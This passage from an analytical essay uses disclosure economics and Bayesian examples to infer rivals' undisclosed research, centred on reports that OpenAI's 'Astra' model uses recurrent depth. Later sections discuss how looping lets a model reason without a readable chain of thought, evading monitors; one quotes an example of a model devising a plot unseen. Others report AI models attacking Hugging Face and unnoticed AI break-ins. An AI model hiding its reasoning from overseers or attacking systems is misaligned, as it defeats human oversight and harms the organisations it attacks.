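In all these models, too, a firm benefits only from what outsiders think of it. But a firm can also profit from using a technique in secret. GCHQ had no customers or investors to impress in 1973, so it had little to gain by announcing public-key cryptography.

### Are people suspicious enough of silence?

Unravelling works only if the people who hear nothing draw the right conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of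 withheld information.

In the earlier example, where every firm has a result and publishing is free, suppose outsiders rate a silent firm at 0.4. Every firm below 0.4 then stays silent, and the true average of those firms is 0.2. If outsiders later saw the hidden results, they would lower their rating to 0.2, and the firms between 0.2 and 0.4 would then publish. Seeing the results that were still hidden would lower their rating again.

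Someone watching a secretive competitor rarely gets that feedback. If she assumes its undisclosed results are better than they are, she may never find out, because she never sees them. Jin and colleagues studied people playing a simple game, and professional investors or rival scientists may be more skeptical. But a sender who correctly expects people to be trusting has good reason to hide mediocre results as well as terrible ones.

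### Why firms hide dead ends

Bad results can embarrass a firm in front of investors and help its competitors. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that start on the same risky line of research, which may lead to a large prize or a dead end. There is also a safe line with a smaller but certain prize. Each prize goes only to the firm that reaches it first.

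In this model, a success is public, for instance because the winner takes out a patent, but neither firm can see which line of research the other is working on or whether it has hit a dead end. A firm that learns the risky line is worthless therefore switches to the safe one without telling anybody, and its competitor carries on with research that can't succeed.

Suppose a firm finds that one line of research is a dead end, and the prize on the safe line is worth 100. If the firm announces the dead end, it must race its competitor for the prize and has a 50% chance of winning. If it keeps quiet, the competitor arrives late or not at all, and the firm's chance might be 80%. Secrecy then raises its expected winnings by 30. If the safe line were worth nothing, the firm would gain nothing by hiding the failure, but Akcigit and Liu find that any positive value makes firms strictly prefer secrecy.

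That result assumes that disclosure earns nothing. If silence is worth only 1 or 2, a modest benefit such as goodwill could outweigh it. Akcigit and Liu design a scheme to reward disclosure, in which a third party collects payments from the firms in advance and then pays them for promptly reporting dead ends. Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki point out in *Rewarding Failure* that intellectual property law rewards successful research but not failures, even though news of a failure would spare other firms fruitless work.

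Competing AI developers fit the model's conditions fairly well. They have many other uses for their researchers, and outsiders can rarely see what those researchers are working on. A developer that found a new training method useless would probably be content to let its competitors spend a few months learning the same thing. The incentive to hide a failure is much weaker for a university laboratory with no close competitor.

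The incentive to hide a failure is also weaker when the failure is dangerous to others. If a competitor repeats an experiment that could lead to a serious accident, the firm that kept quiet may suffer too, from the accident or from the regulation that follows. Dead ends in Akcigit and Liu's model waste only time and money, so the model can't show how firms would weigh this risk.

### What a rival's inaction can mean

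Firms in a race also learn from what their competitors fail to announce. In Akcigit and Liu's model, a firm may abandon a promising line because its competitor hasn't patented anything. Suppose the line has a 0.6 chance of being good, and the competitor has worked on it for a year, with an even chance of having reached an answer. The chance of seeing no patent is 0.5 if the line is good and 1 if it is a dead end, so the absence of a patent lowers the probability that the line is good from 0.6 to 0.43.

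The firm may then switch to the safe line too early. Akcigit and Liu find that when this happens, the less productive firm always switches first. That makes sense, because its competitor is faster, so the competitor's lack of a patent is more informative.

*Negative Results in Science*, by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, studies a similar problem in a race to invest in a risky project. A player that can invest first should ask why its competitor hasn't already invested, since the competitor may have privately received bad news. The paper compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where winning suggests that the other bidders valued the prize less.

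For example, suppose a technique has an even chance of being sound, and two laboratories can each run a small private test of it. A sound technique passes the test 80% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time. The technique passes one laboratory's test, which raises that laboratory's estimate that it is sound from 0.5 to 0.67. The laboratory then notices that the other one hasn't gone ahead. If the other laboratory certainly ran the test and would have gone ahead after a pass, it must have seen a fail, and the first laboratory's estimate falls to 0.40. If there was only an even chance that the other laboratory ran the test, the estimate falls to 0.60.

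So when a group believes it is the first to use a risky technique, the apparent lack of earlier users may be evidence that others tried it and stopped. This evidence is stronger if others were likely to have tested the technique, but the low duplication rates in science suggest that for most ideas nobody else did.

Players who know about this effect wait for more evidence before they invest. Competition pushes them to invest too early if the goal is to avoid unprofitable projects, and keeping negative results private makes them more cautious. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore argue against requiring scientists to disclose negative results when competition is severe.

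Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren (2023), in *The Effects of Rivalry on Scientific Progress under Public vs Private Learning*, take a more favourable view of openness. In their model, two researchers each run a series of experiments, and either can stop at any time to publish a mundane result first, giving up the chance of a breakthrough. When they can see each other's results, they experiment for longer and do better overall if it is very uncertain whether a breakthrough is possible, breakthroughs are rare even when possible, and experiments often produce nothing. In other conditions, secrecy can lead to more experiments, because a researcher who can't see a competitor's progress may worry less about losing the race.

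The two papers judge outcomes by different criteria. Someone worried about ill-advised projects may welcome the caution that secrecy produces, while someone worried about shallow research may prefer openness. Neither paper offers much reason for a firm in a race to reveal its failures voluntarily. In Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues' model, researchers don't have that choice, because their results are either all visible or all hidden.

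### Publishing to stop a rival's patent

A firm can also gain by publishing its results. Patent examiners compare each application with the prior art, which is roughly everything the public already knows, and reject inventions that are not new or would have been obvious. The legal scholar Gideon Parchomovsky suggested that a firm losing a patent race might therefore publish what it has. The publication could narrow or block the leader's patent and leave the trailing firm free to use its own work.

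Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, doubt that trailing firms could do this often. American law at the time favoured whoever first conceived an invention. Even after a rival published the whole invention, the first inventor usually had a year to file, and could use the publication to finish faster. If the trailing firm published its partial progress and still couldn't complete the invention, a court might treat that failure as evidence that the invention wasn't obvious, which would strengthen the leader's patent. The United States now favours the first inventor to file, so a rival's publication is a greater threat to a leader that hasn't filed than it was then.

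Lichtman and colleagues think leaders may have better reasons to publish. Suppose a patent is worth 100, and a trailing firm would have to spend 25 for a 30% chance of winning it. Its expected gain of 30 exceeds the cost, so it stays in the race, and the leader's expected gain is 70. If the leader publishes enough to reduce the patent's value to 80, the trailing firm expects only 24 and quits, which raises the leader's expected gain to 80. Publishing can also discourage competitors by showing them how far behind they are. A nineteenth-century inventor tested his pavement on a major avenue in Boston for six years, where every competitor could see that he had it, without losing his right to a patent.

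A publication is hard to interpret because a firm that suddenly publishes technical details may be well ahead or may have given up on winning. Silence can also mislead, because a trailing firm can threaten to publish and then accept a favourable licence in return for keeping quiet.

A publication can count as public in law even if few people are likely to read it. Lichtman and colleagues cite authority for the view that a paper in a foreign language, available in a single foreign library, may be enough to bar a patent. A firm that wants to block a competitor's patent without helping the competitor therefore has a reason to publish somewhere obscure. An outsider who reads only the leading journals would then wrongly conclude that the firm had disclosed nothing.

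### Sharing some of it with some people

Scientists have more options than telling everyone or telling no one, though these models mostly treat disclosure as a choice between those two. Nelson (2016), in *How to Share "A Really Good Secret"*, used 46 interviews and 58 oral histories to study how researchers in biotechnology and digital audio shared important techniques. These included recombinant DNA, which inserts a foreign segment of DNA into an organism, and PCR, which copies small amounts of DNA. He focused on knowledge of how to perform each technique, which is more valuable to a competitor than knowing that the technique exists.

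Nelson found four main tactics: relying on trust, withholding selected information, delaying sharing, and taking out patents. Each lets a scientist be open about some of the work while protecting the rest.

A long list of publications is therefore poor evidence that a company reports everything it tries. Nelson cites a count of 68,186 papers from 20 large pharmaceutical firms between 1980 and 1994. Companies publish to attract staff, collaborators and investors, and they can do this without revealing dead ends or the crucial details of a success. Publishing can also help hide an attempt. According to Akcigit and Liu, the mathematician Andrew Wiles published one of his old papers every six months while he worked in secret on Fermat's Last Theorem, so that colleagues would not guess what he was doing. Anyone looking for a gap in his publications, as Flyorov did with American physics, would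 not have found one.

Whether a rival gains by disclosing an attempt also depends on the audience. In *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Competing Academic Researchers*, Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues surveyed bioscientists in Germany and the United Kingdom about answering private requests for data, materials or methods, and about presenting unpublished results in public.

| Characteristic of the scientist or field | Answering a private request | Presenting unpublished results publicly |
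|---|---|---|
| More competition | Less likely | Less likely |
| Patents matter for reputation | Less likely | Less likely, with a larger effect |
| Larger research team | More likely | Less likely |
| No tenure | Less likely | No effect |

Haeussler and colleagues explain the differences by what a scientist hopes to get back. Scientists who answer a private request may need a favour from the same person later, and those with permanent jobs are more likely to get it. Presenting early results brings comments from the audience, but members of a large team can already get comments from each other. The survey covers academics doing ordinary research, so it can't show how a company would treat a risky experiment. It does suggest that a large team that never presents its unfinished work may still answer a colleague's direct question.

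### The incentives for a risky technique

Suppose a company has now tested a risky technique. The table below lists the main consequences of disclosing the test. Entries marked with an asterisk have some support in the models or studies above, and the rest are judgement.

| What telling affects | The technique worked | It failed without doing harm | It caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Gains priority and prestige* | Gains very little* | May gain some respect for candour |
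| Funding | Attracts investors, staff and partners* | Lowers investors' opinion of the project* | Probably drives investors away |
| Copying | Helps competitors catch up* | Saves competitors from a dead end* | Helps competitors avoid the same accident |
| Reputation | Improves, unless people object to the test itself | Ends any suspicion of something worse* | Suffers, though probably less than if someone else reveals it |
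| Legal exposure | Can block a competitor's patent,* but may reveal that the company broke a rule | Small, unless the test itself broke a rule | Invites claims, but silence may breach a duty to report |

The support for these entries is uneven. The entries on credit, funding and copying after a success rest on research that Nelson reviews, and the one on patents rests on Lichtman and colleagues. Akcigit and Liu's model covers copying after a failure. The entry on funding after a failure follows from Dye's model, but only for results below the threshold. Milgrom's argument requires that people already know about the test, so disclosing a failure ends worse suspicions only if they do.

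The column on harm is entirely judgement because none of these models includes a victim, a regulator or a leak. If a harmful attempt is treated as a result close to 0, Dye's model implies that the company will say nothing as long as outsiders can't tell whether it ran the test. But victims may speak out, and a company that expects them to will want to speak first. A harmful attempt is therefore most likely to stay hidden when its victims don't know about it, as with the AI break-ins that two organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

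The column on success combines two kinds of news that a company can disclose separately: what it achieved and how. Anthropic, for example, announced what Mythos Preview could do but not how it had trained the model. For an AI developer, this is often the most attractive choice because it brings most of the benefits in the table and gives competitors little to copy. An outsider should then expect to hear about the capability but not the attempt. A company that wants to patent a technique, however, has to describe it.

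She can use the table to choose a separate reporting probability for each outcome. The company from earlier had a 0.17 chance of having tried a risky way to train AI models. Suppose that if it did, the chances of success, harmless failure and harm were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. She might guess that she would have heard of a success with probability 0.5, since the company could easily have credited the improvement to something else. She might guess 0.05 for a harmless failure, which the company has strong reason to hide from its competitors, and 0.3 for harm. Her overall reporting probability is then only 0.21, so hearing nothing lowers her estimate that the company tried from 0.17 to 0.14. If the company did try and she heard nothing, there is a 72% chance that it failed harmlessly, a 19% chance that it succeeded and a 9% chance that it did harm.

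## What traces does an undisclosed attempt leave?

The laboratory in the last example heard nothing about the company's experiments, but outsiders often have a little more information. A journalist may publish a leak, a company may make an odd purchase, or a new model may do something that earlier models couldn't. The missing physics papers that Flyorov noticed in 1942 were this kind of trace. To weigh a trace, an outsider has to ask how likely it would have been if the rival had never made the attempt. Even a suspicious trace is no evidence of an attempt if it would have been just as likely without one.

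### How a trace can appear without an attempt

Hiring is usually weak evidence of an undisclosed attempt. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that at least two more researchers were leaving Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI start-up, one of them for OpenAI. The large developers recruit all the time, so an outsider should expect moves like this whatever OpenAI is working on. A hire is stronger evidence if the person is known for one narrow technique, though the new employer may still want them for something else.

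A purchase can be strong evidence if it is hard to explain any other way. Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who writes about language model design, mentions reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac Minis and Mac Studios. Developers don't train large language models on desktop computers, but they could use the computers to teach a model to operate one. The model receives a picture of the screen and chooses a click or a key press, and training rewards it for completing the task. It is hard to think of another reason for an AI developer to want so many Macs. Raschka also notes a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that OpenAI was training GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on about 100,000 of Nvidia's processors. We can infer almost nothing about OpenAI's techniques from that, because any model on that scale would need many processors.

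A patent application is good evidence that somebody at the company had the idea, but weaker evidence that anyone tried it, because an inventor can apply without having built anything. The evidence also comes late, since patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after the first filing.

Prices and speeds change for too many reasons to identify a technique. Recurrent depth saves memory because the model reuses the same stored layers, but estimates of how much computing power it saves vary widely. Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...* (2026) cites studies that put the saving at 50% to 90%. Raschka describes a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models that need similar computing power to run, and found a saving of about 7% to 18% in training. Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns*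 (2026) reports that Anthropic released new models at the start of that month and cut the price of typical work by around 25%. Recurrent depth could have contributed to a cut of that size, but so could cheaper processors, a smaller model or a lower profit margin.

Unusual performance is more informative when the technique predicts something specific, because almost any improvement could raise a model's overall score. Recurrent depth should help a model solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and Astra is exceptionally good at this. In one independent test, its odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. For example, if Fable completed 30% of such tasks, Astra would complete 79%.

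However, a more capable model may need to write less. Raschka points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, writes 80% more than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar results. He thinks this is probably because bigger and better-trained models make fewer mistakes, which would also explain part of Astra's advantage.

An outsider can multiply the likelihood ratios of several traces only if the traces don't share an innocent explanation. A better-trained model might score higher, produce shorter outputs and cost less to run without a new architecture. Someone who counted those as three separate signs of recurrent depth would be far too confident.

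### When one model's output resembles another's

Distillation, or training a model on a competitor's outputs, can leave a resemblance between the two models' outputs. In August 2026, researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk published a study of similarities between open-weight and closed models. According to The Indian Express, they found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, produced text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on certain questions. One model each from DeepSeek and Thinking Machines showed no such similarity to Claude Opus. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

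The two models that didn't match are evidence against the idea that all good models tend to reason in the same words, but two is a very small sample. A common rule of thumb for small samples is to add one to the number of matches and two to the number of models tested. Here that gives (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or a 25% chance that a model would match without any copying. If copying would produce a match with probability 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 3.2. That would raise a prior of 0.4 to 0.68, which is well short of proof.

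The calculation also assumes that neither comparison model was built by copying, but OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of copying one of its models. Even if some of Kimi K3's reasoning came from Claude, Moonshot might have got it indirectly, for instance from a dataset that someone else compiled.

### One leak and five articles

On Tuesday 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, a news site reported that the model used recurrent depth. The article was The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, and it sat behind a paywall, so many people would have learned of the claim from other outlets:

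- Rediff, on 2 September, attributed it to unspecified "reports".
- Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quoted TechCrunch, which had cited The Information.
- Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, in Turkish, also relied on TechCrunch.
- Kahn, writing in Fortune on 3 September, credited The Information.
- Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, on 4 September, did the same.

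Suppose that before a report said Astra used recurrent depth, an outsider gave this a probability of 0.2. She thinks that if Astra did use it, there was a 0.3 chance that a reporter would discover and publish this by then. If it didn't, she puts the chance of a false report about this particular technique at 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.02, or 15. Her prior odds were 1 to 4, so the report raises them to 15 to 4, a probability of 0.79.

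Suppose she never saw the original report and treats each of the five articles as a separate discovery worth a factor of 15. She would multiply her odds by 15⁵, or about 760,000, and conclude that the claim had about a 1 in 190,000 chance of being false. But the other outlets would probably have repeated The Information's report just as readily if it had been wrong. Once she knows about the original report, each repetition therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and all five articles together leave her probability that the claim is true at 0.79.

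It often isn't clear whether a second reporter had a separate source. Suppose there is an even chance that the second reporter just followed the first. A reporter who follows the first publishes an article with probability 0.5, whether the claim is true or false. An independent reporter publishes with the same probabilities as before, 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.02 if it is false. The overall chance of a second article is then 0.40 if the claim is true and 0.26 if it is false, a ratio of only 1.5. The second report loses most of its value as evidence because copies are so much more common than scoops. The Information also ran *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers*, but two articles from one outlet may easily rely on the same people.

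An article that repeats a leak can still add new information. Kahn and Axios both reported OpenAI's responses, which were more informative than their repetition of the leak.

### Recurrent depth before the leak

The history of recurrent depth shows how much an outsider could have inferred at each stage. An ordinary language model passes data once through a stack of perhaps 100 layers to produce a token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs the data through some of its layers more than once before producing the token. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model with four layers that uses the middle two three times. The data go through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, which gives the model a depth of eight, and the model produces no text between the passes.

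*Universal Transformers*, a 2018 paper co-written by Google researchers, described the basic idea. In February 2025, Geiping and colleagues described a more ambitious version with 3.5 billion parameters. According to Raschka, they varied the number of loops at random during training so that whoever ran the model could later choose 8, 32 or 64. Results on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, levelled off after about eight loops, while results on mathematics and programming kept improving.

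By then an outsider could be almost certain that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all knew of the idea. Google researchers had publicly tested an early form of it. The outsider had no specific evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, although either could easily have afforded a small experiment.

In July 2025, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, contributed to a paper on monitoring models' reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats models that reason in human language as an unusual opportunity for safety. In October, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, published Ouro, a family of looped models. The 2.6-billion-parameter version runs the same 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192. In November, Korbak (2025), then a researcher at OpenAI, listed a shift from reasoning in text to reasoning in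 internal numbers as one of four threats to monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*.

Ouro showed that ByteDance had trained a small model this way. It made the technique look more practical for other companies, but it wasn't evidence that any of them had used it. OpenAI's researchers had expressed concern about the technique, possibly because they had already seen it work in the laboratory, but their concern might also have meant that the company would avoid it. Both explanations were plausible, so an outsider had little reason to raise or lower her estimate of the chance that OpenAI had tried it.

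In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, people on social media began to suggest that it was a looped transformer. Gomez (2026) turned this theory into working code in *OpenMythos*. He states at the start that the project has no connection with Anthropic and relies only on public research and speculation, but he later writes that Mythos "almost certainly" has a mechanism for deciding when to stop looping.

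The theory that Mythos was a looped model rested on similarities between its behavior and published findings about such models. Mythos seemed very good at unfamiliar problems with many steps and less consistent at recalling facts, and research suggested that looping helps with reasoning more than with storing facts. But an excellent ordinary model could easily give the same impression. If the probability that observers would describe Mythos this way is 0.9 for a looped model and 0.8 for an ordinary one, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and a prior of 0.1 rises to about 0.11. The code doesn't raise it further, because it shows only that somebody could build a looped model, not that Anthropic had.

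Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed or denied the guess. Astra's large lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in the test is slight evidence that Anthropic's later models don't loop as much as Astra does, but it doesn't rule out a modest amount of looping. An outsider could learn nothing about OpenAI or Google DeepMind from the April guess.

In July 2026, Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model, ran its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that a third pass brought little improvement for the extra computation. At least one working model now used recurrent depth, but the largest developers had still not disclosed whether theirs did.

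### What OpenAI's response added

The Information's report changed OpenAI's situation, as the calculation above suggests. Pachocki replied on social media within two days, complaining of "confused reporting" and saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

Pachocki's wording leaves open whether Astra loops. Raschka notes that OpenAI could have reached the same depth with twice as many ordinary layers. But if Astra had no loops, the simplest way to correct the report would have been to say so. Suppose Pachocki would have chosen this wording with probability 0.5 if Astra looped and 0.1 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 5, which raises the outsider's estimate that Astra loops from 0.79 to 0.95. The ratio should be smaller if OpenAI never discusses its architectures, because Pachocki might then have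 avoided a flat denial in either case.

According to Kahn, other OpenAI researchers went further and said the company had limited its use of the looped design so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. If he paraphrased them accurately, they conceded that Astra does loop. Axios reported the next day that OpenAI disputed The Information's reporting, but the objection seems to concern the technique's effect. The company told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this was not intentional. A reader who saw only that OpenAI "disputes" the report could easily have thought the company denied using recurrent depth.

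Pachocki's statement is more useful as a limit on how far OpenAI had gone. Nobody outside the company knows how many layers GPT-4 had, but Astral Codex Ten suggests 120 for the sake of argument. Astra's depth could then be at most 240. If Astra had 60 layers and looped all of them, it could make at most four passes. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong post, similarly guesses three or four loops. But if Astra looped only 10 of the 60 layers, it could make up to 19 passes through them, because 50 + 10 × 19 = 240. The statement therefore limits the total computation between tokens much more tightly than the number of loops.

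Little has emerged since then to settle the remaining doubt. Pachocki discussed the future of monitoring in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay of 6 September, and *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes his admission that the ability to rely on monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Raschka wrote on 9 September that there was still no official confirmation of the architecture, though he thought looping "highly likely". Understanding AI later dropped that caution and described recurrent depth as a technique "introduced with Astra". But it again cites Pachocki's statement as evidence of how much Astra loops, so its description shouldn't count as new confirmation.

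Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Korbak, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers mentioned rumours inside the company that they had tipped off The Information, which they denied doing. If OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak, that would suggest the leak contained something true. But the firings are only weak evidence of this to an outsider, because OpenAI didn't publicly say it fired them over a leak, and the three gave different accounts of what they had been told.

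### Discussing, testing, training and deploying

The Information also reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed recurrent depth, according to Mynet, which got this from TechCrunch. This doesn't show that all three companies were using it, because a company can discuss a technique without testing it, run a small test without training a major model, or train a major model without releasing it.

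| Developer | Discussed recurrent depth | Tested it | Trained a large model with it | Deployed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Almost certainly | Very probably | Very probably, in Astra |
| Anthropic | Reportedly | Probably | Unknown | Unknown, apart from the guess about Mythos |
| Google DeepMind | Reportedly | Yes, in Google's published research | Unknown | Unknown |
| ByteDance | Yes | Yes | Unknown, since Ouro is small | Released Ouro for anyone to download |

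The entries are judgements from the evidence described so far. Evidence that a company reached a later stage normally settles the earlier ones, since a company that deploys a looped model must have trained it and almost certainly ran tests first. Evidence of an earlier stage doesn't settle the later ones. Suppose an outsider put the probability that Anthropic had discussed the technique at 0.97 and the probability that it had tested it at 0.70. Learning for certain that Anthropic had discussed it would raise the second figure only to 0.70/0.97, or about 0.72. Staff at a company that relies on reading its models' reasoning would discuss a threat to that method whether or not anyone there was experimenting with it.

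Published research is only partial evidence of an undisclosed attempt. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Shen, 2026), a Microsoft publication of 18 September, shows that somebody at Microsoft was working on designs of this kind, but not that a Microsoft product uses one.

Each stage also leaves different traces. A small internal test needs few people and no special equipment, so outsiders may never learn of it without a leak. A large training run involves more staff and may require unusual purchases. Deployment lets customers measure how the model behaves, so there is more evidence about Astra than about anything OpenAI tried and abandoned. It is therefore hard for outsiders to find out whether a rival has tested a technique, because testing is the stage they are least likely to see.

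### Why critics were worried and Raschka wasn't

An ordinary model can do only so much thinking before it has to write something down. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an evil plot that takes 1,000 layers of processing to devise. A model with 100 layers would have to record its progress about ten times, and somebody monitoring its chain of thought might notice. A model that looped those 100 layers ten times could finish the plot without writing anything down.

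If Pachocki's statement is accurate, Astra is far from that point. Several critics told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. According to Mynet, Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could greatly increase looping until monitoring no longer worked. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July.

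A deeper ordinary model could pose the same problem, but a comment on the LessWrong post gives a reason to worry more about loops. Making an ordinary model deeper makes it slower and more expensive to train, and its depth is then fixed. A developer can train a looped model cheaply with a few loops and try adding more afterwards, perhaps with a little extra training. Geiping and colleagues' model very rarely used 64 loops in training, but they could still run it with 64.

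Raschka was much less alarmed. In his first response, he called looping "a tiny architectural tweak" and pointed out that a looped model can still write a chain of thought. Looping adds computation before each token, as extra ordinary layers would. He expects a looped model to write less only because it is more capable, which has been true of larger models for years. OpenAI's system card for Astra records that the model's reasoning became substantially harder to monitor, but Raschka argues that this doesn't show looping was the cause. He thinks most of Astra's improvement probably came from better training methods and data. He also notes that users would see little difference, because OpenAI had hidden most of its models' reasoning from them since 2024.

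He is persuasive about what the evidence on Astra shows. None of the published results separates the effect of looping from the effect of a generally better model. But his point about users doesn't answer the critics, who mainly want developers and investigators to be able to read the reasoning. Their main worry is how far developers will take the technique, and a small change in Astra doesn't rule out a large one later.

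Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability" started by the reporting on the leak. If rivals had concluded that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning, they might have felt free to do the same, even though the claim was exaggerated. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, whose writer was still very alarmed about Astra, concedes that the leak briefly made the situation look worse than it was.

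A rival deciding how to respond would learn more from Astra's depth than from confirmation that it loops, because looped and ordinary models can have the same depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a definition by Google DeepMind researchers and proposes a way to estimate how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words. Redwood wants AI companies to publish this kind of information about their architectures. Pachocki's "factor of two" is a rough figure of this kind, but so far his statement is the only evidence outsiders have for it.

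## What can sealed records and unverified claims establish?

OpenAI has sealed files that would show whether Astra loops, and how often. Outsiders aren't allowed to read them, so they have to work out what they can infer from the secrecy. Pachocki's unverified claim about Astra's depth poses a different problem. It is public, but outsiders can't check it, so they have to decide how far to believe it.

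### What a seal reveals

Secrecy always has a trigger, either somebody's decision or an automatic rule. What a seal reveals depends mostly on what triggered it.

When a judge seals a document in an American lawsuit, the public list of filings often still shows who is suing whom and when the document was filed. The seal may protect a business secret, a child's name or a police investigation. Some seals involve no judgement about the contents. Whistleblowers who sue under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, must file every complaint, strong or baseless, under seal for at least 60 days.

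**Classification.** A US official who marks a document "secret" is asserting that its release could seriously damage national security. The marking is evidence that the subject is sensitive, but it is little evidence that the work succeeded. GCHQ marked Ellis's 1970 report SECRET when he had shown only that public-key encryption was possible in theory. Under US law, information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment anyone produces it, even if the design would never work.

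**Trade-secret filings.** There is no public register of trade secrets. Outsiders see a claim to one when a company sues over a theft or asks a regulator to withhold part of a filing. The claim shows that the company thinks the information is worth money, but not that a technique worked. Under the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most American states' laws, the results of expensive research proving that a process will *not* work can also be a trade secret.

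An outsider often won't know that a company has filed a confidential report with a regulator. If she does, she needs to know why the company filed it. An incident report shows that the company thought something had met the legal threshold for reporting, but a quarterly report is due whether or not anything happened.

Suppose a former employee sues the company from the earlier examples, which an outsider gives a 0.17 chance of having tried a risky training method, and the judge seals one exhibit. If the probability of sealing is 0.9 for an exhibit that describes an attempt and 0.8 for any other technical exhibit, the likelihood ratio is 1.125 and the outsider's estimate rises only to 0.19. If the court hardly ever sealed anything, and the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.02, the estimate would rise to 0.75. Technology companies routinely ask courts to seal technical documents, so the smaller change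 is more realistic. People who treat a seal as an admission are usually assuming, without checking, that sealing is rare.

A sealed record establishes that somebody could answer the question. There may also be a date when it will be unsealed, or a reader who is free to say something about it.

### Proving a date without revealing the content

An inventor may want to keep a result secret but prove later that she had it. The French Academy of Sciences has long accepted sealed notes, *plis cachetés*, for this purpose. It records the date of deposit and keeps the note closed until the depositor or heirs ask for it or a century has passed.

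The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin sent the Academy a sealed note in February 1940, while he was serving in the French army, and killed himself that June as German troops approached. The Academy opened the note in May 2000 at his family's request. It contained work on random processes that anticipated parts of the theory that later made Kiyosi Itô famous. For sixty years, even the Academy, which held the note, couldn't have said whether anyone had reached those results before Itô.

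In 1610, Galileo announced a discovery about Saturn as a scrambled string of letters. Kepler rearranged them into a sentence about two moons of Mars instead. An anagram is a poor commitment because its author can choose among several solutions later. The cryptographic hashes that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview don't have this weakness, since finding a second text with the same hash is practically impossible. Adding a long random string to the text before computing the hash prevents readers from identifying a short message by testing guesses. The hash also needs a date that its author can't alter, such as a publication date.

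Encryption can serve a similar purpose. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set AI systems a challenge called First Proof, made up of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. The organisers encrypted their own solutions and released them a week later, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Someone who had saved the encrypted file could then confirm that it already contained the solutions.

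None of these methods shows that the text is true, since a fabricated laboratory notebook can be hashed as easily as a genuine one. An author can also commit to several incompatible texts and open only the one that turns out well. A company might deposit one note reporting that a technique is safe and another reporting that it is dangerous, so an outsider should ask how many commitments remain unopened. The recorded date is also only the latest date by which the author had the idea. Williamson thought of key exchange well before he wrote it up, so a hash of his paper would not have shown when he thought of it.

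### Who may read a developer's confidential reports?

Several bodies now receive confidential reports from AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and, in some circumstances, a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards. The biggest companies must also send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All of these reports are exempt from the state's open-records law.

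In the European Union, providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadline for a first report at two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Providers must also keep technical documentation, including a description of the model's architecture, and give it to the AI Office on request. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. The AI Office could therefore find out whether a model sold in Europe uses recurrent depth, but confidentiality rules would prevent it from telling a competitor.

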